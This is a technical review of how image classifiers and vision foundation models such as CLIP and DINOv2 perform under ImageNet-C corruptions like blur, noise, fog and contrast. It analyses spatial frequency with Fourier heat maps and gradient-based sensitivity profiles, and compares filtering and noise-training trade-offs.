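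The two data sources differ most on the weather corruptions. Training on ImageNet-21K removed 8% of the errors on fog and 5% on frost, about the same as on clean images, while training on Instagram data removed 30% and 23%. Substantially reducing errors on fog and frost may take far more than ten times as much data, or Instagram may contain more foggy and icy scenes. The networks also differ, so this comparison is less controlled than the ones within each column.

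### Different weaknesses at the same clean accuracy

Some of these gains could come from better general accuracy, but that explanation fails for two networks in Basart's results. ResNet-50 has a clean error of 22.4% both after pretraining on ImageNet-21K and after training on ImageNet alone with squeeze-and-excitation modules, which strengthen or weaken each feature depending on the whole image.

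The pretrained network gets about 45% of the low-contrast images wrong, while the one with extra modules gets 61% wrong, the same as an ordinary ResNet-50. The network with extra modules does better on elastic transformation, with an error of 47% against 52%. The two have nearly the same error on Gaussian noise.

This comparison covers only one pair of networks, but it fits the larger table. Contrast errors changed greatly with both sources of extra training images and hardly at all when the architecture or depth changed. Errors on elastic transformation showed the opposite pattern.

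### How the meanings of "hard" compare

For the Instagram network, glass blur is the hardest of the noise, blur, contrast and fog corruptions. It has the highest error, the highest CE (72), the largest gap to clean accuracy and the smallest improvement from extra data. Zoom blur is the second hardest on all four measures, and contrast and fog are the two easiest.

Whether impulse noise is harder than motion or defocus blur depends on the measure. The network makes slightly more errors on impulse noise (47%) than on either blur (43% for each). Dividing by AlexNet's error reverses the order, giving a CE of 51 for impulse noise, 55 for motion blur and 53 for defocus blur. The new data also reduced errors on impulse noise by 28%, but errors on the two blurs by only 17–18%.

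The ranking of corruptions also changed within this experiment. Impulse noise and glass blur were about equally hard after training on ImageNet alone, but 12 points apart with Instagram pretraining.

Glass blur looks even worse on relative CE. A billion extra images made the Instagram network much better overall, but glass blur still lowers its accuracy by 42 points, compared with 39 for AlexNet. Elastic transformation is the only other type that lowers the Instagram network's accuracy more than AlexNet's, by 25 points compared with 21.

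Part of the reason could be that these networks rely heavily on texture. Orhan tested them on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the ImageNet version's matched the shape 25.9% of the time and the Instagram version's 39.1%. The widest network reached 42.8%, compared with 95.9% for people. Glass blur scrambles fine texture but leaves an object's outline mostly in place, so it should hurt a network that relies on texture. But noise also spoils texture, and the Instagram images helped a lot with noise, so reliance on texture can't be the whole explanation.

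### Better training can reduce the glass blur errors

Many of the remaining glass blur errors are avoidable. Basart also trained the 88-million-parameter ResNeXt-101 on ImageNet alone with DeepAugment and AugMix, which both alter training images. DeepAugment randomly damages the weights of a network built for another task, such as image compression, then passes a photograph through it. This distorts the photograph in ways that nobody designed by hand.

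With these altered images, error on glass blur fell from 65% to 45%, well below the 59% that the network reached with a billion extra photographs. Error on Gaussian noise fell from 60% to 32%. The mCE was 44.5, slightly better than that of the widest Instagram network, which has more than nine times as many parameters.

Fog error, by contrast, was higher after augmentation (38%) than after Instagram pretraining (34%). Clean accuracy was also much lower after augmentation, at 79.9% against 85.4% for the widest Instagram network. Glass blur still had the highest error of the 15 types, followed by zoom blur at 44%.

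Some of DeepAugment's distortions may resemble blur or noise, which would make the test easier than it looks. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that glass blur stays hard only because it destroys the information in the picture.

### Transformers and image-text models

Wang and colleagues provide averages for a much wider range of models, including transformers. They found that mCE fell roughly in line with rising parameter count up to about 100 million parameters, and that larger networks gained very little more. Their results also show how much this trend depends on the model family. The table compares models of different sizes within a family, all with ImageNet as their last training stage.

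| Family | Pretraining data | Parameters (millions) | mCE | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxViT | none | 119 → 212 | 46.5 → 46.0 | 84.9 → 84.9 |
| MViTv2 | none | 51 → 218 | 44.5 → 41.9 | 84.2 → 85.1 |
| ConvNeXt | ImageNet-21K | 89 → 198 | 47.1 → 47.1 | 85.5 → 86.3 |
| Swin | ImageNet-21K | 88 → 197 | 44.7 → 41.7 | 84.7 → 85.8 |
| BEiTv2 | ImageNet-21K | 87 → 304 | 37.5 → 28.6 | 86.1 → 87.4 |
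| ViT | ImageNet-21K | 87 → 304 | 61.8 → 39.7 | 78.0 → 84.4 |
| CLIP-style ViT | LAION-2B image-text pairs | 87 → 304 → 632 | 50.3 → 48.3 → 39.8 | 85.2 → 86.3 → 87.2 |
| CLIP ViT | OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 87 → 304 | 50.7 → 38.7 | 85.1 → 87.6 |

Doubling the size of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, did not improve its mCE. The larger BEiTv2, a transformer that learns to fill in hidden patches, has an mCE almost 9 points lower than the smaller one. The larger model classifies 77.8% of the corrupted images correctly on average, less than 10 points below its accuracy on clean images.

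Among the image-text models, the effect of the training data depended on model size. At 87 million parameters, models trained on OpenAI's 400 million pairs and on LAION-2B's roughly two billion pairs performed almost equally, but at 304 million, the model trained on OpenAI's smaller collection was nearly 10 points better. Further training on the labelled ImageNet-12K collection lowered the larger LAION model's mCE from 48.3 to 40.0 but raised its clean accuracy by only half a point.

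The training procedure matters too. The ResNet-50 that Wang and colleagues tested has an mCE of 68.0, and Basart's has 76.7. Both have the same architecture and were trained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet images, so a better training recipe probably explains most of the difference. The difference is larger than the gain Basart found by increasing the number of layers from 50 to 152. Comparisons between model families are therefore weak evidence about the effects of size or data unless the training procedure is the same.

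A model that makes fewer errors can have less reliable confidence. Wang and colleagues measured calibration error, the mismatch between how confident a model is and how often it is right. They compared two transformers, VOLO-D3 with 86 million parameters and VOLO-D5 with 295 million. The larger model had a lower mCE (42.9, against 46.9 for the smaller one), but its calibration error on corrupted images was 2.3 times AlexNet's, compared with 1.7 times for the smaller model.

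DINOv3's ImageNet-C score of 19.6 is better than any of these, but the paper used a different testing procedure, so the exact gap between it and BEiTv2's 28.6 isn't meaningful.

### Mild corruptions in CLIP and DINOv2

*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* reports results by type for mild image changes. It tests four CLIP encoders and two encoders from DINOv2 (DINOv3's predecessor) on nine types of change, each at five evenly spaced strengths.

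The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, by CLIP ViT-L/14 and DINOv2 ViT-g/14, which has 1.1 billion parameters. Clean accuracy on ImageNet is 68.4% for CLIP and 86.6% for DINOv2. On Food101, a dataset of 101 kinds of food, it is 92.0% for CLIP and 94.1% for DINOv2.

| Change to the image | Strengths tested | CLIP, ImageNet | DINOv2, ImageNet | CLIP, Food101 | DINOv2, Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
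| Glass blur | blur width 0.2–1.0 | 9.4 | 3.7 | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| Defocus blur | radius 1–5 | 8.3 | 4.4 | 10.3 | 7.1 |
| Frost | weight of the ice 0.2–0.6 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 12.7 | 9.1 |
| Elastic transformation | scaling factor 0.01–0.05 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| JPEG compression | quality 70–30 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Fog | density 0.5–2.5 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation 0.02–0.10 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
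| Brightness | amount added 0.1–0.5 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Contrast | factor 0.7–0.3 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

Both models do much worse on blur than on noise, fog or contrast here, but the strengths tested were not equally demanding. For noise and contrast, four of the five settings are no stronger than ImageNet-C's mildest level. For defocus blur and fog, three of the five reach or exceed that level. The models' robustness to fog is therefore more impressive than their robustness to noise or contrast changes, which the study barely tested at strengths that are difficult in ImageNet-C.

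The order also depends on the task. Frost is the worst of the nine corruptions on Food101 for both models. It is also by far the worst when DINOv2 estimates how far away each part of an indoor scene is. Frost raises the typical error from 0.35 to 0.47, while defocus blur raises it to 0.39 and contrast leaves it unchanged.

DINOv2 loses less accuracy than CLIP on every change to the ImageNet photographs. But DINOv2 is also larger and has a classifier trained on ImageNet labels, while CLIP matches each picture to the label names. So the gap can't be attributed to DINOv2's self-supervised training alone.

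The same study measures how far each change moves the encoder's output, a list of numbers called an embedding. It treats the embeddings of an image and its altered versions as points, and finds the smallest ball that contains them all. The radius of the ball is

$$R = \min_{c}\ \max_{k}\ \lVert f(P(x,k)) - c \rVert_2$$

where $f(P(x,k))$ is the embedding of image $x$ altered at strength $k$ and $c$ is the centre of the ball. All embeddings have length 1, so the radius runs from 0 (no movement) to 1.

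When CLIP and DINOv2 encoders are the same size, neither is steadier under every corruption. JPEG compression moves DINOv2's embeddings less than CLIP's (0.038 against 0.084), as do Gaussian noise, glass blur, contrast and fog. Defocus blur moves DINOv2's embeddings more (0.146 against 0.108).

The embeddings of the larger CLIP transformer move more than those of the smaller one under all nine changes, while the larger DINOv2 is steadier than the smaller. Larger CLIP models don't necessarily make more mistakes. Among CLIP models with further training on ImageNet, Wang and colleagues found that larger ones make fewer. An encoder that gave every image the same embedding would be perfectly steady but useless, and a larger CLIP model's embeddings may move more because they represent more detail.

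The radius is more informative within a single model, where its correlation with lost accuracy across the nine changes on ImageNet is 0.92 for CLIP and 0.89 for DINOv2.

### Heavy noise and an easier task

*SwordBench* found a different order with stronger corruptions. It tested frozen CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 encoders, with a small classifier on top, on ten ImageNet classes, including pizza, church and tractor. At severity 4, only Gaussian noise and shot noise lowered accuracy consistently across the encoders. CLIP's accuracy began to drop noticeably at severity 3 for Gaussian noise and at severity 4 for shot noise.

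Because the test used only ten very different classes, the result is good evidence that heavy noise disrupts even coarse recognition in these encoders. It is much weaker evidence on whether blur would be harmless on the full thousand classes.

The benchmark also looked at whether a simple correction could undo the damage. For SigLIP 2, it searched for a direction $v$ in the encoder's output that marks the presence of a corruption, and then removed that component from each output $h$:

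$$\bar{h} = h - (v^{\top}h)\,v$$

Most of the methods for finding $v$ detected shot noise and glass blur almost perfectly. But even with the best method, removing $v$ from the encoder's output recovered only about 7% of the accuracy lost to shot noise and 19% of the accuracy lost to glass blur. Either the noise has also changed the output in ways that vary from picture to picture, or the encoder has lost much of the information about the object in the picture.

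### CLIP at the highest severity

The most detailed results for CLIP come from research on test-time adaptation, which adjusts a model using unlabelled test images as they arrive. Papers in this field usually report the unadapted model's accuracy for comparison. The table is from *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026). PTA is that paper's own method, and TDA is another adaptation method.

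These figures are probably for severity 5 only, since *From Inference to Adaptation* (2026) describes that as the standard protocol. They are not comparable with the five-level averages for ResNeXt-101.

| Corruption type | CLIP accuracy (%) | With TDA (%) | With PTA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 13.0 | 9.6 | 12.9 |
| Elastic transformation | 13.6 | 14.2 | 14.4 |
| Impulse noise | 13.7 | 11.2 | 13.9 |
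| Shot noise | 14.4 | 11.5 | 15.2 |
| Glass blur | 15.8 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| Contrast | 17.6 | 16.3 | 17.3 |
| Defocus blur | 24.1 | 24.8 | 24.5 |
| Motion blur | 25.0 | 23.9 | 25.6 |
| Zoom blur | 26.6 | 25.0 | 26.3 |
| Frost | 30.7 | 32.8 | 32.1 |
| Snow | 32.6 | 35.1 | 33.6 |
| Pixelation | 33.0 | 38.8 | 33.5 |
| JPEG compression | 33.5 | 33.8 | 35.2 |
| Fog | 37.0 | 38.7 | 37.4 |
| Brightness | 55.0 | 56.5 | 56.6 |
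| Average | 25.7 | 25.8 | 26.3 |

All three kinds of noise are now harder than any of the blurs, although glass blur is close behind. Contrast caused almost no trouble in the mild test, but its error is now about 19 points higher than fog's. The much harsher contrast setting at severity 5 probably explains most of that, and Inception v3 showed the same pattern.

Whether noise or blur is harder for CLIP depends largely on the strength of the corruption. Weak noise reduces its accuracy only slightly, but very strong noise leaves it almost unable to recognise anything. Of the noise, blur, contrast and fog corruptions, only glass blur is among the hardest in both the mild and the severe test.

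Adaptation doesn't help all corruption types equally. TDA barely changed the average because a gain of almost 6 points on pixelation and smaller gains on snow and frost offset losses on noise. PTA gained a little on most types and nothing on Gaussian noise or glass blur.

A stronger adaptation method improves CLIP's accuracy on the hard types without a larger network. *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 36.1% on ImageNet-C, up from 24.5% for unadapted CLIP, and its method outperforms the others it compares on each of the 15 types. The adapted model still misclassifies nearly two thirds of the corrupted images.

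## Measuring the spatial frequencies of corruptions and model errors

To test whether spatial frequency explains why some corruptions stay hard, researchers have to measure which frequencies a corruption changes and which ones a network is sensitive to. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) measured both with the Fourier transform in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*.

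### The Fourier transform of an image

The discrete Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of waves, striped patterns whose brightness rises and falls smoothly. Each wave has a direction, strength and position, and its frequency is the number of cycles it completes across the image. The zero-frequency wave is flat and gives the image's average brightness. In an image 224 pixels wide, the finest stripes complete 112 cycles, alternating between light and dark at every pixel.

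For an image $x$ of $N$ by $N$ pixels, the coefficient of the wave that completes $u$ cycles in one direction and $v$ in the other is

$$\hat{x}(u,v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{a=0}^{N-1}\sum_{b=0}^{N-1} x(a,b)\,e^{-2\pi i(ua+vb)/N}$$

The coefficient is a complex number. Its size is the strength of the wave, and its angle determines where the stripes fall. The transform loses no information, since adding all the waves together restores the original image.

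The energy of an image is the sum of its squared pixel values. With the scaling above, the squared sizes of the coefficients add up to the same total, by Parseval's theorem. Researchers can therefore divide the energy of any change to an image exactly among the frequencies.

A row of four pixels is small enough to work through by hand. Take the row (10, 4, 2, 4) and treat it as circular, so that the last pixel is next to the first. It is the sum of three waves:

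$$(10,4,2,4) = 5\,(1,1,1,1) + 4\,(1,0,-1,0) + 1\,(1,-1,1,-1)$$

The flat wave has an energy of 100, the one-cycle wave 32 and the two-cycle wave 4. The total is 136, which equals $10^2+4^2+2^2+4^2$. Excluding the flat wave, which represents the average brightness, the two-cycle wave has only 1/9 of the energy.

In photographs, too, low-frequency waves each carry more energy than high-frequency ones, and a wave's energy is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its frequency. Yin and colleagues therefore call a corruption "high-frequency" or "low-frequency" only relative to natural images.

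### The frequencies that each corruption changes

Yin and colleagues classify a corruption $C$ by the change it makes to an image, $C(X)-X$. They calculate how much of the change's energy is in high frequencies:

$$\frac{\lVert H(C(X)-X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert^2}$$

Here $H$ is a filter that keeps only the high frequencies. For the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10, it keeps waves that complete at least three cycles both horizontally and vertically. That covers 27² of the 32² coefficients, so noise with equal energy at every frequency would score 71%. The threshold is low, since a wave with three cycles across the image is still a coarse pattern. The filter also removes perfectly vertical stripes, however fine, because they don't vary from top to bottom.

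The table shows three corruptions applied to the four-pixel row. The blur replaces each pixel's value with half that value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. The noise adds an independent random number with variance $\sigma^2$ to every pixel, so the energies listed for noise are averages.

| | New row | Change | Energy of change: flat | One cycle | Two cycles | Share in two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
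| Contrast halved | 7.5, 4.5, 3.5, 4.5 | −2.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 1/9 |
| Blur | 7, 5, 3, 5 | −3, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 1/3 |
| White noise | random | random | $\sigma^2$ | $2\sigma^2$ | $\sigma^2$ | 1/4 |

Lower contrast and blur weaken the one-cycle wave equally here, but the blur removes the finest wave completely, while lower contrast only halves it.

The same reasoning applies to whole photographs. Lowering contrast by a factor $k$ changes a photograph $X$ with mean $\mu$ by $(k-1)(X-\mu)$. This change contains every wave in the photograph except the flat one, all multiplied by $k-1$, so it has the photograph's mix of frequencies, which are mostly low. Apart from rounding, the mix is the same at every severity.

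However, the size of the change is a poor guide to difficulty. Between severities 4 and 5 of the contrast corruption, the energy of the change grows by only 11%, yet Inception v3 lost about two thirds of the accuracy it still had at severity 4. The remaining contrast halves between those two levels, but this changes $C(X)-X$ only slightly.

White noise has a flat spectrum, meaning its expected energy is the same at every frequency. Each coefficient is a sum of $N^2$ independent random numbers, each multiplied by a factor of size $1/N$, so its expected energy is $N^2 \times \sigma^2/N^2 = \sigma^2$. Most coefficients belong to fine waves, so noise has a larger share of its energy at high frequencies than a photograph does.

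The noise in ImageNet-C is not perfectly white, partly because Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the images as JPEG files and partly because the code clips pixel values. At severity 5, clipping raises the average value of black pixels from 0 to about 0.15 and lowers that of white pixels from 1 to about 0.85. Strong Gaussian noise therefore also lowers the contrast, which is a low-frequency change. Impulse noise lowers it too, because replacing 27% of the values with black or white at random reduces the average contrast by 27%.

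A blur multiplies each wave by a factor $K(u,v)$, called the frequency response of the blur. The factor is 1 for the flat wave and close to 0 for very fine ones. The change is therefore

$$\widehat{C(X)-X}(u,v) = \left(K(u,v)-1\right)\hat{X}(u,v)$$

At low frequencies $K-1$ is almost zero, so little changes. At high frequencies the blur removes nearly the whole wave, but photographs have little energy there. Most of the change per wave comes from the frequencies in between, near the lowest frequency that the blur erases completely. For a disc of radius $R$ pixels in a 224-pixel image, that frequency is about $137/R$ cycles. For ImageNet-C's defocus blur, it is about 46 cycles at severity 1 and 14 at severity 5. Severe defocus is thus a much lower-frequency corruption than mild defocus, though researchers usually give both the same label.

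Fog is closely related to low contrast. For a photograph that reaches full brightness, the fog rule amounts to blending the picture $x$ with a cloud pattern $m$:

$$x' - x = w\,(m - x), \qquad w = \frac{a}{1+a}$$

Replacing the cloud with the image's flat average would make this exactly the contrast corruption. The $-wx$ part has the same mostly low frequencies as the photograph, and the cloud adds more low frequencies. In yamle's code, each halving of the grid divides the random offsets that form the cloud by the square of the decay setting. That square is 4 at severity 1 and about 2 at severity 5, so even the roughest fog is smoother than a typical photograph.

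Later researchers have used much the same grouping. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (Saikia, Schmid and Brox, 2021) classifies brightness, contrast and fog as low-frequency, and noise and blur as high-frequency. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) places elastic transformation in between, because it changes both low and high frequencies by smaller amounts.

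Researchers can give the same corruption conflicting frequency labels if some look at the corrupted image and others look at the change from the original. *Family Matters* (Doloriel, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes blur as concentrating an image's energy in low frequencies, which is true of the blurred image. In the four-pixel example, the blurred row has no energy in the finest wave, but a third of the change's energy is in that wave.

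Papers also draw the boundaries between "low", "middle" and "high" frequencies differently. *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (Bucarelli, Wani and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models with 78 variations of 21 kinds of image change, including geometric changes and objects blocking the view. About 76% of the observations involved low-frequency changes and only about 4% high-frequency ones, but the paper's middle bands include much of what earlier work called high-frequency. The percentages also depend on which changes it tested.

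In the ResNeXt-101 comparison, the gains from extra data did not divide along high and low frequencies. Instagram pretraining helped a lot with both contrast and noise, which are at opposite ends of the frequency scale, but little with glass blur, which is on the same side as noise.

### Fourier heat maps

To find out which frequencies a network reacts to, Yin and colleagues add one wave at a time to the test images:

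$$\tilde{X}_{u,v} = X + r\,v_0\,U_{u,v}$$

$U_{u,v}$ is a single wave with a norm of 1, where the norm is the square root of the energy. The number $v_0$ sets the strength, and $r$ is randomly +1 or −1. A Fourier heat map shows the network's error for each wave as one coloured square, with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

For ImageNet, Yin and colleagues used a norm of 15.7 and all 50,000 validation images. The map at this strength covers the central 63-by-63 block of coefficients, or waves of up to 31 cycles in each direction. Each wave corresponds to two mirror-image coefficients, so the block contains about 2,000 different waves. Testing all of them on every image takes about 100 million classifications.

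A norm of 15.7 spread over a 224-by-224 image channel typically changes each pixel by 0.07, slightly less than ImageNet-C's mildest Gaussian noise, at 0.08. But some single waves of this strength reduced accuracy to below 30%, and at a norm of 24 some reduced it to below 10%, though people could still recognise the object. The ordinarily trained ResNet-50 was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Training on noise made it more robust to high frequencies and less robust to the lowest ones.

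Single waves may be so effective because a convolution applies the same filter everywhere in the image. Like a blur, it strengthens or weakens each wave without mixing it with others. Tsuzuku and Sato proved in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) that a single wave is the input change that most disturbs a convolutional network with only linear layers and no downsampling. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, so the proof only partly explains their behaviour.

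Heat maps are limited because they add waves of the same norm at every frequency, although natural images vary far more at low frequencies than at high ones. A broad wave may resemble ordinary variation in lighting, while an equally strong fine wave is unlike almost anything in the network's training images. Low error in the centre of the map could therefore partly reflect the network's familiarity with low-frequency variation.

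Real corruptions also change many waves at once, and blur and contrast weaken waves already in the picture instead of adding new ones. The positions of the waves matter too, so two corruptions with matching spectra can affect a network very differently. Yin and colleagues created random noise with the same average spectrum as fog, but training a network on it made the network worse at classifying foggy images.

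*Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) used a related method to test 14 people and 76 networks on low-contrast grey photographs, with noise limited to one band of frequencies at a time. Noise interferes most with recognition when it covers the frequencies the observer is using. For people, the most important band was 28 to 56 cycles per image. Shao, Ren and colleagues note in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) that ordinary networks rely on a broader and more variable range. Yin and colleagues' ImageNet map at a norm of 15.7 stops at 31 cycles in each direction, so it covers only a small part of the human band. Their map at a norm of 40 covers the full spectrum, but the error is at least 95% over a large area around the centre, so the frequencies there are hard to tell apart.

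### Sensitivity from gradients

*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) uses the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the input image, instead of testing each wave separately. The loss measures how wrong the network's answer is, and the gradient $J$ gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. The Fourier transform of $J$ gives the same information for each wave, because the transform preserves lengths and angles and only changes the coordinates.

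They then group the waves into rings by their distance $r(u,v)$ from zero frequency, rounded to a whole number, and calculate each ring's share of the total:

$$P_k = \frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k}\lvert\hat{J}(u,v)\rvert^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\geq 1}\lvert\hat{J}(u,v)\rvert^2}$$

The total leaves out the flat wave. The final profile averages the results from 1,000 validation images, each of which takes only one forward and one backward pass through the network. *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers* (2022) used a similar measure but transformed the gradient of each colour channel separately. Krishnamachari and colleagues average the channels first, which can cancel out opposite effects in different colours.

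Networks trained normally on ImageNet were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, most of all the middle ones. Those trained on CIFAR-10 were most sensitive to high frequencies, and those trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, to low frequencies. A network's frequency sensitivity therefore depends partly on its training images.

Krishnamachari and colleagues checked these profiles against heat maps. The CIFAR-10 network made most errors when the researchers added medium or high frequencies, and the SVHN network when they added low or medium ones. Both results were consistent with the gradients.

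The two methods can still suggest different frequency sensitivities for the same network. The ring at distance $k$ contains about $2\pi k$ coefficients, so a network equally sensitive to every wave would have an even heat map but a gradient profile that rises with frequency. The gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, while a heat map shows the effect of changes large enough to cause errors.

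The shares $P_k$ add up to 1, so they don't show how sensitive the network is overall, but the heat-map tests do. Averaged over all waves with a norm of 4, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 31.5%, but the SVHN network's only from 96.4% to 77.4%. A heat map also needs only the network's predictions, so it works for commercial models whose gradients are unavailable.

Some researchers measure sensitivity from adversarial examples instead. Shao and colleagues, for example, calculate the spectrum of the small changes that fool a network. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that such spectra closely match their gradient profiles, which is expected because the usual attacks follow the gradient.

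### Frequencies that a network needs

A network can be very sensitive to a frequency that it doesn't need for classification. Yin and colleagues tested what information each part of the spectrum contains by training and testing networks on filtered ImageNet images. Networks reached over 30% accuracy on images that kept only the lowest frequencies and looked like blobs of colour. They reached about 50% on images that kept only high frequencies and were almost invisible to people. Guessing among the 1,000 labels would give 0.1%.

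Both ends of the spectrum therefore contain a lot of information about the label, and some of it may be redundant. The two figures depend on where Yin and colleagues set the filters, so they don't show that high frequencies are more useful in general. In fact, accuracy fell much faster as the team removed low frequencies than as it removed high ones.

A trained network can fail on filtered images even when they contain enough information to identify the objects. Krishnamachari and colleagues removed all waves above five cycles from CIFAR-10 test images, and an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 18.6%. They trained another network with a penalty on sensitivity to medium and high frequencies, and it was 78.3% accurate on the same filtered images. The low frequencies were therefore enough to identify most of the objects, and most of the ordinary network's errors came from its dependence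 on finer detail.

Networks can also rely too much on low frequencies. Şirin and colleagues trained networks on images where texture matters more than shape, such as tissue samples and fabrics. The networks relied mostly on a few of the lowest frequencies, which contain things like shading and camera effects. These frequencies were easy to learn from, but higher ones predicted the label better. When Şirin and colleagues removed those lowest frequencies from both training and test images, accuracy rose by up to 10%.

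Because of that dependence, even the mildest fog greatly reduced the networks' accuracy on the texture tasks. Removing the low frequencies improved accuracy by up to 40%. Mild Gaussian blur did little harm to the networks trained on unfiltered images, because they hardly used the detail it removed.

### Predicting errors from frequencies

If a network's dependence on certain frequencies causes its errors, changing the frequencies it receives should change which corruptions are hard. Yin and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-50 with either a low-pass or a high-pass filter in front of it. The low-pass filter keeps only waves of up to 22 cycles in each direction. The high-pass filter removes only waves that are constant horizontally or vertically, which amounts to subtracting the average of each row and column.

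The table shows the ordinary network's accuracy and how many points each filter added or removed. Yin and colleagues applied the corruptions in memory, without JPEG files, and averaged the results over the five severities.

| Corruption type | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Effect of low-pass filter | Effect of high-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 41.9 | +18.1 | −7.3 |
| Pixelation | 58.3 | +9.6 | −5.9 |
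| Defocus blur | 50.2 | +7.8 | −6.1 |
| Shot noise | 42.9 | +6.0 | −4.6 |
| Elastic transformation | 56.4 | +5.7 | −3.8 |
| Impulse noise | 42.1 | +5.3 | −4.7 |
| Zoom blur | 36.6 | +5.1 | −8.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | +4.1 | −5.1 |
| Brightness | 69.8 | −7.6 | −0.5 |
| JPEG compression | 66.3 | −9.4 | −2.4 |
| Contrast | 44.5 | −9.8 | +4.6 |
| Fog | 57.2 | −16.8 | +7.4 |
| Clean images | 76.2 | −5.4 | −1.2 |

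The two filters had opposite effects on most corruption types. Removing fine detail helped with noise and blur but hurt on contrast and fog, while removing the broadest patterns did the reverse. JPEG compression was an exception, since both filters made it harder. These results are good evidence that frequency matters, because the filters directly control which frequencies the network can use.

The low-pass filter removed about 31% of the glass blur errors without any extra photographs, but it lowered clean accuracy by more than 5 points. Instagram pretraining removed only 9%, though this was measured on a different network, ResNeXt-101, and on the compressed test files.

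Saikia and colleagues found a similar trade-off without filtering the input. They penalised rapid variation in the output of a network's first layer. This reduced errors on high-frequency corruptions but increased them on brightness, contrast and fog.

This trade-off can be avoided. Krishnamachari and colleagues used their gradient measure as a training penalty, which changes a network's sensitivity without deleting anything from the image. They trained on 25 ImageNet classes and tested at severity 2. Making the network more sensitive to low frequencies raised accuracy on defocus blur from 59.2% to 71.5%, as expected, but it also raised accuracy on contrast from 40.9% to 46.6%. Encouraging sensitivity to all frequencies raised accuracy on contrast more, to 53.0%, and raised accuracy on fog from 44.6% to 59.7%. A network that uses many frequencies may still be able to classify an image from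 the remaining ones when a corruption damages some of them.

A correlation between frequency sensitivity and robustness also doesn't show that one causes the other. Shao and colleagues studied networks trained to imitate activity in the human visual system. Those that relied more on the 28-to-56-cycle band were much more robust to adversarial attacks, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But training networks directly to favour that band did not improve robustness and sometimes reduced it. Favouring low frequencies helped only modestly, even though it shifted the networks' sensitivity much further than the brain data had. These results concern adversarial attacks, so they don't rule out a stronger causal link for noise or fog.

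Bucarelli and colleagues tried to predict errors by combining a corruption's spectrum with a measure of what the model uses. They multiplied the spectrum of a vision-language model's attention map, which records how strongly the words of a question draw on each part of the image, by the energy of the image change at each frequency. In their four main tests, this overlap had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.42 with how far the model's answer probabilities moved, so it accounts for roughly 7% to 17% of the variation. The attention maps are very coarse, at 12 by 16 patches in one dataset, and a map that varies quickly from patch to patch doesn't necessarily mean that the model uses fine detail within each patch.

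## Why training on noise can worsen fog and contrast

The simplest way to prepare a network for noisy photographs is to add random noise to its training images. Networks trained this way handle noise much better, but Ford and colleagues found that they can do worse than ordinary networks on fog and low contrast. This could be because they rely on different spatial frequencies.

### The losses on fog and contrast

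Ford and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on images with added Gaussian noise, choosing the noise level for each image at random between zero and an upper limit. They compared these networks with an ordinary one and with an adversarially trained one, which had learned from images altered slightly to cause errors. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five severities unless marked severity 5.

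| Corruption type | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Noise up to 0.1 | Noise up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 | 84.6 |
| Impulse noise | 53.3 | 68.8 | 81.5 | 84.5 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 71.5 | 51.8 |
| Fog, severity 5 | 76.6 | 44.2 | 38.0 | 24.0 |
| Contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 | 41.5 |
| Contrast, severity 5 | 85.7 | 55.3 | 19.4 | 18.0 |

Stronger training noise increased the losses on fog and contrast. Part of the loss at the 0.4 limit is a general drop in accuracy, since that network is 76.5% accurate even at the mildest contrast setting, where the ordinary network reaches 94.7%. Less of the loss is general for the network trained with the 0.1 limit, which loses about 3 points on the mildest fog but 39 on the most severe.

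The size of the loss also depends on the ordinary network used for comparison. Yin and colleagues report almost the same scores for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, but their ordinary network averages only 82.3% on contrast. Adversarial training therefore appears to lower the contrast score by 5 points in their paper and 15 in the other. The loss on fog is about 17 points in both.

On ImageNet, Ford and colleagues trained Inception v3 with noise up to 0.4. This training lowered average accuracy from 60.0% to 54.0% on fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% on contrast when they corrupted the test images in memory. The loss on fog was 2 points at severity 1 and 11 points at severity 5.

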